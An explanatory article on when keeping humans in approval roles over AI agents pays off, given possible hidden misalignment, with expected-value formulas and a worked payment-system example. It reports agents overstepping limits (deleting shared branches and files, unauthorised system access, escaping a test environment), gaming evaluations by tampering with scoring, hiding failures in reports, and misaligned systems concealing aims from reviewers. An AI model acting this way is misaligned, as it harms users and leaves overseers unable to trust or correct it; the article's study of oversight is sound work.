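# The expected value of keeping humans in decision roles when AI may be misaligned

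## Human decision roles as a hedge against hidden misalignment

A human decision role is a position in which a person can approve, refuse, stop or reverse an AI system's decisions. One example is a developer supervising a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how the company's own agent, Claude Code, originally stopped by default for approval before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which such a stop matters. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names fit a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one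 machine. A developer who reads that command before it runs can refuse it and keep the branches.

The drawback of this protection is that a developer who must approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and most of these interruptions probably prevent no harm because the commands are safe. In August 2026 the company therefore made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, with a second program that allows routine commands and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

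The company has decided that a person's approval is worthwhile for only some commands. Choosing which ones is harder if the agent's aims might differ from the developer's in a way nobody has noticed.

### The forms of the role

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A decision role is narrower than oversight. Someone who watches agent activity but cannot halt it is monitoring the system without holding a decision role.

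Mitchell and her co-authors trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. A developer at the approval prompt may be doing all three at once, but only preventing and authorising can affect whether the command on the screen runs, since training can at best improve a later model.

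The role takes four main forms, which differ in when the person acts and what happens if they do nothing. Under approval, nothing runs until someone agrees, so inattention only delays the work, although careless approval can let a harmful action through. Under a veto, the agent proceeds unless someone stops it, so inattention lets everything through. Under sampling, someone reviews, say, one in fifty of last week's changes and undoes the bad ones. This takes far less work, but it cannot reverse some harms, such as a leaked password. Withdrawal takes the whole system out of service, as when the developer revokes the agent's access or the firm stops using the model. It does not require anyone to understand each action, but it does require grounds for suspicion, and by the time those emerge, other work may depend on the system.

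*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy that covers nearly the same roles. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, which is roughly a veto. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, a role that includes both sampling and withdrawal. The same work rates approval of each decision as the strongest control and the slowest, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Review from over the loop can handle high volume, but people learn of individual harms late. The work recommends combining the forms according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above some value or those that affect vulnerable people.

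Some developers already work like this. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses the automated check for all of his own coding, with three or four sessions open at once, and looks in only when he needs to. When the agent reviews other teams' code for him, he goes back to approving each item.

### Hidden misalignment and ordinary error

Hidden misalignment means aims or dispositions in an AI system that conflict with the aims of its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, and that nobody has detected. It is one of several reasons why an agent might do something harmful. Anthropic lists four for its coding agent:

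- Overeager behaviour: the agent is pursuing the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would allow, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an act will reach, as when it treats a shared resource as a private test copy.
- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and these redirect the agent.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

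The four cases are less distinct than the list implies. A stable tendency to overstep would count as misalignment under the definition above, and as hidden misalignment until someone noticed it. The cause may not matter much to the person at the prompt, since refusing the command prevents the harm in all four cases. A calculation that counts only hidden misalignment will therefore understate the role's value, because the same person also catches some ordinary mistakes.

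The cause matters a great deal for which other safeguards could do the job instead. Ordinary errors tend to scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give this idea a measurable form. Put the same multiple-choice question to a model thirty times. If the right answer is C and the model picks B every time, its error is what statisticians call bias. If its wrong picks wander among A, B and D, the error is variance. Total error splits into the two:

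error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of an AI's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. An AI that pursues a wrong goal should make consistent errors, which count as bias.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, generally with at least thirty samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Bigger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They infer that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than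 the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is some comfort, but it does not rule out hidden misalignment. The main measurements need tasks with a known right answer, and the team believes that training did not meaningfully misspecify the goal in the tasks they chose. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. A disposition that appears only in rare circumstances would also barely affect an average over ordinary questions. And bias does not prove that a model has a bad goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it just as consistently.

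One of their side results bears directly on human roles. When they averaged a model's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Averaging repeated answers is therefore an easy way to reduce scattered error when a task allows more than one attempt, but it does not correct a consistently wrong aim. Correcting that requires a check from outside the model, which a person might provide.

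Misalignment also spreads differently from scattered error. All copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so they share the same dispositions. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one command. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, the average is one harmful act, and the chance of more than ten is about one in a hundred million. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model has a flaw which the command triggers in every copy, the average is still one harmful act, but the actual number is either none or a thousand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that when institutions come to rely on shared models, failures that would once have stayed isolated may become correlated. They add that none of this requires malice, since a poorly specified objective or unexpected generalisation from training can produce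 dangerous behaviour.

The last difference is that a misaligned system may conceal its misalignment, whereas a mistaken command looks the same whether or not anyone is watching. A misaligned system capable enough to model its overseers might behave well in exactly the cases they examine, and a clean record of reviews would then be weak evidence about the rest. Milder, related problems already exist. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose stated reasoning does not reflect what drove their actions, and to agents whose reports hide failures. Both findings show that a reviewer cannot simply take an agent's own account as evidence, though neither shows a hidden goal.

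### Expected value

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a £2,000 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and insuring it for that year costs £60. Without insurance, the owner's expected loss is 0.05 × £2,000 = £100. The policy removes that loss for £60, so the owner is £40 better off on average. If the chance of theft were 1%, the expected loss would be £20, less than the policy costs. The policy breaks even at a 3% chance of theft, where the expected loss is £60.

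This assumes that the insurer always pays. If it pays only two claims in five, then at a 5% chance of theft the policy is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × £2,000 = £40, which is less than the premium.

Keeping a person in a decision role has the same structure. The premium is the reviewer's time, the delay, and the sound decisions the reviewer blocks by mistake. The probability is the chance that the system is misaligned and acts on it. The loss is whatever the harmful act would destroy. The insurer's reliability corresponds to whether the person notices the harm and can do something about it. The formula in the next section has a separate term for each of these.

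The comparison between human review and insurance is imperfect in ways that affect the expected-value calculation. An insurer sets its premium from records of thousands of thefts, but no comparable record exists for a fault nobody has detected. A theft policy also pays out however the thief went about it, whereas an AI that conceals its aims lowers the chance that a reviewer notices, so review is weakest against the danger it was meant to guard against. People reasonably insure their houses at premiums above the expected financial loss, because losing a house does more damage to a life than its price suggests. Similarly, for acts that nobody can undo, the calculation has to measure how bad the outcome would be, and a repair bill may be a poor guide to that.

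Researchers have begun to write the trade-off down formally. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), an agent works through T stages and a person reviews K of them, with K smaller than T because nobody can review everything. Each review at a stage s costs c(s). For a schedule S of reviews, the total loss is

J(S) = L(S) + Σ c(s),

where L(S) is the expected loss from work that departs from what the person wanted, and the sum runs over the chosen stages. One more review is worth adding if it lowers L by more than it costs. The model has the agent choose by the Bayes decision rule, meaning that it takes the act with the lowest expected loss given what it knows so far. That describes an assistant unsure of its instructions better than one with a concealed aim, for which the probability of misalignment has to enter separately.

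### The instrumental case for human involvement

The question grows out of a wider argument about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, hold that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour and judgement, and that replacing these piece by piece with AI could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any system seizing power. (A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), picks out the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress that such scenarios share.)

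People disagree about whether losing that influence would be bad in itself. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats it as a grave harm whatever else happens, because a person under another's control has become closer to a slave. On that view, a human decision role has value even when the machine would have decided just as well. Matthew Barnett took nearly the opposite position in a comment under the forum version of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He wrote that few people now regret the aristocracy's loss of influence through the industrial revolution, since individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off and most other people gained. AI systems with their own aims might likewise gain relative power through peaceful trade, without making individual people poorer.

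Someone persuaded by Barnett still has a reason to keep people in decision roles. His hopeful outcome depends on what AI systems do with their power, and when misalignment is hidden, the systems' principals are wrong about what they will do. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that a good future without human control is possible but very hard to bring about, and that the odds look worst for those who lose control unintentionally. This case for human decision roles is instrumental because it rests on the harm people may prevent, not on any value in their involvement itself.

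Unlike the appeal to autonomy, the instrumental case also depends on whether the human role prevents harm. A developer who approves every command without reading it prevents nothing and still spends the time, so on instrumental grounds that role should be fixed or removed. If people could establish that a system was aligned and reliable, the instrumental reason would disappear, but the objection from autonomy would remain. So would the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, who do not think that aligning individual systems is enough to keep whole societies serving human interests.

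The instrumental case can also hold for some forms of the role and fail for others. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that delegation alone does not disempower people, so long as they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A developer might find that approving each command isn't worth the effort, and hand that job to an automated check. Keeping the power to shut the agent out altogether takes little effort on an ordinary day and may prevent a loss that far outweighs it, so its expected value should be calculated separately.

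## The formula and a worked example

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed giving the job of detecting failures in a system to either a person or a machine, whichever has the higher expected value. The calculation uses each candidate's probability of a miss (a failure that goes unnoticed) and of a false alarm, along with the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions.

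To see how such a comparison works, let P be the probability of a failure, m a candidate's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The expected cost of relying on that candidate is

P · m · (cost of a miss) + (1 − P) · f · (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a pump has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. A missed failure costs $10,000 and a needless shutdown costs $100. A technician misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good days. A sensor misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of good days. The technician's mistakes then cost $10.99 a day on average and the sensor's cost $6.95, so the sensor should have the job. If the daily chance of failure falls to 0.1%, the technician's mistakes cost $2.00 a day and the sensor's cost $5.20, so the technician should have it. The better choice changes because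 there are fewer failures to miss, so false alarms make up more of the cost.

### Misses, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method resembles signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) sets out the theory for the operator of a weapon that picks its own targets, and it applies equally well to a developer reading an agent's commands. Harmful commands look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but some sound commands look more suspicious than some harmful ones. The developer therefore needs a threshold, and refuses any command that looks more suspicious than the threshold allows.

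The theory treats the developer's ability to tell harmful commands from sound ones separately from their choice of threshold. This ability is called sensitivity, or d′, and it is the distance between the average harmful command and the average sound one, measured in standard deviations. Better tools or training might raise it. Moving the threshold doesn't change it, and only exchanges misses for false alarms.

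The best place for the threshold depends on the prior and the costs. The developer should refuse a command when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a harmful command as from a sound one, where

β* = (odds against harm) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If one command in 1,000 is harmful and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β* is about 10, so the developer should refuse only on fairly strong evidence of harm. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much, β* is about 0.1, and the developer should refuse even some commands that look more likely sound than harmful.

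*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures this tradeoff for language models that audit other systems' work. Giving the auditing model a detailed record of how the work was done cut its miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised its false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed record is worth having only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If only one item in 20,000 were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 300,000 times as bad.

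### The formula, term by term

Sheridan and Parasuraman's question needs a small change when misalignment is hidden, because the machine itself may have failed. The options are to add a person or to delegate, which means letting the AI system's decision stand. Delegation can be treated as a detector that never raises an alarm, so it misses every harmful act and blocks no sound ones. The value of a human decision role is the difference in expected value between adding a person and delegating.

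L is the loss from one harmful act that nobody stops, p is the probability that the system has hidden misalignment, and h is the probability that a misaligned system acts harmfully in a given decision. The loss requires both misalignment and a harmful act, so the expected loss per decision without a reviewer is p·h·L. It is useful to separate p and h because a misaligned system might behave well nearly all the time, and because evidence about one may be little help in estimating the other.

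A reviewer removes only part of this loss. They notice a harmful act with probability d, and once they have noticed, they avert a share a of the harm. The expected benefit per decision is therefore

p · h · d · a · L.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, multiplied probabilities in the same way for a car that warns its driver. When the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver has not reacted, a warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver is doing nothing, and the driver then responds. If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of success, the warning works 73% of the time. Automatic braking prevents more accidents because it does not depend on the driver's response. But braking by mistake can get the car hit from behind, whereas a mistaken warning is only a nuisance. Human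 decision roles may involve a similar trade-off, since a reviewer who can halt a whole system can prevent more harm than one who can only give warnings, but can also do more damage with a false alarm.

The friction has two parts. Reviewing a decision costs k, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The reviewer also blocks a fraction f of sound decisions by mistake, and each of these loses a value B. Since a share 1 − p·h of decisions is sound, false alarms cost (1 − p·h)·f·B per decision on average. Subtracting both costs from the benefit gives the value of the role per decision:

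**V = p·h·d·a·L − k − (1 − p·h)·f·B**

If V is positive, the role's benefits outweigh its drawbacks on average. This formula is a synthesis made for this reference, and Sheridan and Parasuraman did not publish it in this form. All the values must be in the same unit. Dollars are convenient, but Douer and Meyer expect real payoffs will usually be judgements of how good or bad an outcome is, without market prices to base them on.

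Other researchers have derived close relatives for ordinary errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads entries from financial documents. Let q be the probability that an entry is correct, c the cost of review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the entry has an expected loss of (1 − q)·L, and reviewing it has an expected loss of c + r·L. Review is better only if

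q < 1 − r − c/L.

Substituting p·h for 1 − q and p·h·(1 − d·a) for r turns the condition into p·h·d·a·L > c, which is the formula for V with no false alarms. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes false alarms in its rule for passing a case to a reviewer, along with the cost of the review and the cases the reviewer wrongly lets through.

V deliberately excludes the benefit of catching honest mistakes and instructions planted by attackers. A person who reads an agent's commands will catch some of both, and they may be far more common than acts of hidden misalignment. Each would add a term of the same form, with its own frequency, detection chance and loss. If a firm's agent makes many expensive mistakes, the savings from catching them might cover the reviewer's cost, and the firm then wouldn't need to estimate p.

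### A worked example

Suppose a firm uses a coding agent to make changes to its payment system, and an engineer approves each change before it goes live. The following figures are hypothetical.

- p = 5%, the probability that the agent has hidden misalignment.
- h = 1 in 1,000, the chance that a misaligned agent makes any one change harmful.
- d = 13.6%, the chance that the engineer notices, taken from a study that the section on noticing describes.
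- a = 0.8, the share of the harm averted once the engineer has noticed.
- L = $10 million, the loss from a harmful change that goes through.
- k = $2, a little over a minute of the engineer's time at $100 an hour.
- f = 2%, the fraction of sound changes that the engineer refuses.
- B = $50, half an hour of the same engineer's time to sort out a wrong refusal.

The probability that a given change is harmful is p·h = 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. With nobody reviewing, the expected loss is $10 million ÷ 20,000 = $500 per change. The engineer averts d·a = 0.136 × 0.8 = 10.88% of that, which is worth $54.40. The friction is $2 for the review and almost exactly $1 for false alarms, so

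V ≈ $54.40 − $3.00 = $51.40 per change.

Few firms would see a result close to this average, because the agent is either misaligned for every change it makes or for none. In the 95% of cases where it is sound, the firm pays $3 per change with no hidden misalignment to guard against. In the other 5%, the engineer is worth about $1,085 per change. A firm that pays for reviews for a year and finds nothing has therefore had the most likely outcome, which alone does not show that the reviews were a poor purchase.

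The engineer will also seem to be wrong nearly every time they refuse a change. Averaged over the possibilities that the agent is aligned or misaligned, they refuse about 2,900 sound changes for every harmful one they catch. Even if the agent is misaligned, the ratio is nearly 150 to one. Anyone who judged the role by the share of refusals that were justified would probably abolish it, even though on these figures it returns about eighteen times its cost.

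V compares having a reviewer with having none, assuming the agent makes the changes in either case, so a positive V does not mean that the firm should use the agent. Here the engineer misses most of the harm, leaving an expected loss of about $446 per change. The $50 is the cost of sorting out an occasional wrong refusal, and the change itself may be worth much more. But if a sound change is worth less than about $450 to the firm, it would do better to keep the agent away from the payment system.

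### Break-even points

The figure for p is the hardest to defend, so it helps to ask how low it could go before the role stopped paying. Setting V to zero and collecting the terms that contain p gives

p·h·(d·a·L + f·B) = k + f·B,

and dividing by everything that multiplies p gives the break-even prior:

**p\* = (k + f·B) / (h·(d·a·L + f·B))**

In the example, this is $3 ÷ (0.001 × $1,088,001), or about 0.28%. The engineer is worth having whether the chance of hidden misalignment is 2% or 5%, so the firm doesn't need to decide between those estimates. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the engineer is not worth having.

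The same method gives a break-even point for each of the other terms, with the rest left as they were.

| Term | Value in the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, p | 5% | 0.28% |
| Harm rate, h | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| Detection chance, d | 13.6% | 0.75% |
| Power to act, a | 0.8 | 0.044 |
| Stakes, L | $10 million | about $551,000 |
| Review cost, k | $2 | about $53 |
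| False-alarm rate, f | 2% | none |
| Value of a blocked decision, B | $50 | about $2,620 |

In this example, the role saves money at any false-alarm rate, because even an engineer who refused every sound change would cost the firm about $52 per change, slightly less than the benefit. This depends on the very high stakes. If L were $1 million, the benefit would fall to $5.44, and the role would lose money once the engineer refused more than about 7% of sound changes.

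Lower stakes alone can also reverse the answer. Suppose the agent works on an internal reporting tool, where a harmful change would cost $100,000. With p still at 5%, the benefit is 54 cents and the friction is still $3, so the role loses about $2.46 per change. Review would pay for itself only if the firm put the chance of hidden misalignment above 28%. If a harmful change cost only $10,000, p* would exceed 100%, so review would not be worth its cost even if the firm knew the agent was misaligned. In that case the firm should stop using the agent, which doesn't require a reviewer.

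Human checks were worth the time in some measured cases but not in others. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on checking briefs drafted by AI. Trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but a wrong figure then reached the client in 22.5% of them. Skipping those checks would have been worthwhile only if a wrong figure took less than about 95 minutes to correct. The task set the correction time at 600 minutes, so the checks were clearly worthwhile.

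*RESCUE* (2026) reports a case with the opposite result, in which automatic monitors stop and reset an AI-controlled robot when its task seems to be failing. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures, more than six times the engineer's detection chance. But resetting a robot that was about to succeed wastes so much work that the monitor would help only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, and the robots would have done better without it. A high detection rate is therefore not enough to justify a safeguard, whether the detector is a machine or a person.

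Another reason to write such calculations down is that people tend to treat very small probabilities, such as one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, as if they were all the same, as Sheridan and Nadler (2006) report in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. In the example, the role gains nearly $8 per change if one change in 100,000 is harmful, and loses nearly $2 if one in a million is. Most people would call both probabilities negligible and are unlikely to know by intuition which one justifies a reviewer.

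### When the person cannot notice or cannot act

The benefit is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. However high the stakes, an engineer averts no harm if they cannot recognise a harmful change or have no means of stopping it.

Improving the other terms does not help much. If d were 0.1%, the benefit would be 40 cents per change, and raising the power to act from 0.8 to 1 would add only 10 cents. Making corrections easier would not have helped in the experiment on AI-drafted briefs either. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. The 16 wrong figures that got through were all in reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line.

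Most of the friction remains when the benefit is gone, because the friction terms don't contain d or a. The engineer's minute costs $2 whether or not they understand the change, and an engineer who cannot recognise harm may still refuse sound changes that look odd. If they give up and approve everything, the false alarms stop too, and V is −k. A useless role costs least in this form, which may help explain how such roles survive.

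Douer and Meyer describe several ways people end up in this position. An organisation may make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the authority to intervene, which makes a close to zero. Or the person may depend entirely on information from the system they are supposed to check, which makes d close to zero. Douer and Meyer also warn that as automation improves, firms may keep people in the loop only to satisfy regulations. These people can still be blamed when something goes wrong, and may face legal liability for outcomes they could barely influence. V leaves out these harms, so a role with no benefit is probably worse than the formula implies.

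### What the formula assumes

V is simple enough to work out by hand because it makes four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

- The terms are independent. Multiplying an average d by an average h is correct only if harmful acts are as easy to notice as the average suggests. Suppose the engineer would notice 27.2% of harmful changes in code they know well and none in code they don't. The average is 13.6% if the agent does harm equally often in both. If it does harm only in the unfamiliar code, the benefit is zero.
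- There is one reviewer. Two engineers who each notice 13.6% of harmful changes would together notice about 25% if their mistakes were unrelated, but barely more than one engineer if they overlook the same things. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a person working alongside an automatic monitor whose information partly overlaps with theirs. It finds that the monitor setting that looks best in isolation is not the best one for the pair.
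- The prior stays fixed. In reality, catching one plainly deliberate harmful act would raise p at once, and the firm would probably withdraw the agent. That would protect every later change as well, whereas V credits the engineer only with the harm averted in the change they caught.
- Review is all or nothing. The formula charges k for every decision, although a firm could review only some of them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that when a reviewer can take only a limited number of cases, the best policy is to send them those with the largest expected saving, so each further review is worth less than the one before.

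The independence assumption also covers d and f, but in signal detection theory both depend on the reviewer's threshold for refusing a change. In the theory's standard version, where the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, an engineer with d = 13.6% and f = 2% has a sensitivity of about 0.96. If the same engineer refused 10% of sound changes, they would catch about 37% of harmful ones. V would rise from about $51 to about $142 per change, provided that a wrong refusal still cost only $50. A firm could make this gain with its current engineer by asking them to refuse more often.

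The formula also treats every act as either harmful or sound. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, argue that many real signals come in degrees and that what counts as a signal varies with context and over time. They let a case belong partly to both categories when counting hits and false alarms. This approach would suit a change that slightly weakens a security check, since engineers could reasonably disagree about whether refusing it was a hit or a false alarm.

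In the payment example, the firm can't rely on counting harmful acts and must estimate p from other evidence, because it has to decide on a reviewer long before it could audit enough changes. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that a kind of task needs about 3 ÷ q clean audits in a row before it can be declared safe to leave unreviewed, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. For one set of tasks in that paper, the acceptable rate was 4.5%, so 67 clean audits were enough. For the firm, review costs more than it saves when fewer than about one change in 363,000 is harmful, so the rule requires nearly 1.1 million clean audits. At 1,000 changes a day, that would take about three years, even if the auditors never missed anything. If they noticed only 13.6% of harmful changes, it would take about 8 million audits.

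## How likely hidden misalignment is

A firm that cannot wait for a million clean audits has to judge its agent on other evidence, most of which concerns misbehaviour that somebody caught. How often people catch misbehaviour depends on both p, the chance that the agent is misaligned, and h, how often a misaligned agent acts on its aims. The payment example used a p of 5% and an h of 1 in 1,000. Harmful changes would be just as common with a p of 50% and an h of 1 in 10,000, but the firm would probably want a different agent if the chance of misalignment were that high.

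Researchers disagree about whether most of the risk of an existential catastrophe comes from AI systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that very rarely do, and the views cited here are personal judgements. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He also believes, less firmly, that the remaining inputs could carry more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that consistently misaligned systems probably account for most of the risk, though rare lapses make it more likely that people end up with such systems.

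### What the risk assessments measure

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. It calls severe, undetected pervasive misalignment in the company's models "very unlikely". For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, which is a claim about p, h and the stakes together.

Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. It thinks each alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A firm could reasonably read "very unlikely" as 2% or as 0.1%, and the break-even prior in the payment example lies between the two.

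In that report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

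A low risk of catastrophe does not imply a low p, because the risk is also low if a misaligned model couldn't do enormous damage before anyone stopped it. METR's main reason therefore gives the payment firm little reason to lower p. It may not be very reassuring about h either, because slipping a $10 million flaw into one company's software takes far less capability than causing a catastrophe. Any reassurance would also stop holding as models improved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

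### Incidents and cheating rates

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

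The list shows that agents do such things, but it can't be used to estimate how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations, and took from those evaluations only the 18 incidents that looked most interesting. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Another 21 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents a company publishes about a new model, and only three come from OpenAI. That difference may reflect what each company discloses more than how its models behave. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The list also contains no misalignment that is still hidden, because somebody noticed every case on it.

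The estimated rate of serious incidents can vary enormously with the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, or one in 47,000, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million.

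Neither figure is a usable h, because a firm would want the rate among decisions like its own. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look, so most of them offered no comparable opportunity.

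The security company Gray Swan avoids the problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

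These rates count acts, so they are closer to h than to p. A rate of 0.8% does not mean a 0.8% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra is misaligned. The rates are not exactly h either, because h is how often a misaligned system does harm in real decisions, and some of this cheating may be ordinary overeagerness. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also counted cheating in cybersecurity tests without prompting any model to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists the results by model, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may miss cases, and cautions that cheating does not imply an intention to deceive.

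The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. It also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to an evaluation.

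Rare cheating is much weaker evidence of low risk than frequent cheating is of high risk. A system that conceals its aims has good reason to do routine tasks honestly, because cheating on them would gain it almost nothing and might expose it. A low cheating rate should therefore reduce a firm's estimate of p only slightly, even though a high rate should raise it.

### What a clean record is worth

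The firm's own reviews are evidence about the agent it actually uses. Suppose an engineer has reviewed n decisions and caught nothing. Leaving ordinary mistakes aside, an aligned agent would certainly produce that record. A misaligned agent would produce it with probability

s = (1 − h·d)ⁿ,

because each decision has a chance h·d of being harmful and being noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new value of p:

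**p_new = p·s / (p·s + 1 − p)**

With h = 1 in 1,000 and d = 13.6%, each review has about a 1 in 7,400 chance of exposing a misaligned agent. After 10,000 reviews with no exposure, s is about 26%, so p falls from 5% to about 1.3%. The size of the fall depends heavily on what the firm assumes about a misaligned agent.

| If the agent is misaligned, it does harm... | Chance of a clean record if it is misaligned | p after 10,000 clean reviews |
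|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 decisions | 26% | 1.3% |
| once in 100,000 decisions | 99% | 4.9% |
| only at high stakes, with no such decision among the 10,000 | 100% | 5% |
| once in 1,000 decisions, and all harm comes to light later | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

The last row is the favourable case. If a harmful change to the payment system always showed up in the accounts within a month, the firm would find out about harm the engineer missed as well as harm they caught, and a quiet year would be very strong evidence. But a backdoor, a concealed way into the system that an intruder might use years later, would leave the accounts looking normal.

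On the assumptions in the first row, about 21,700 clean reviews would bring p down to the break-even prior of 0.28%. That is far fewer than the 8 million audits in the earlier calculation, which assumed nothing about h. The number is lower only because this calculation assumes that a misaligned agent would do harm as often as once in 1,000 changes.

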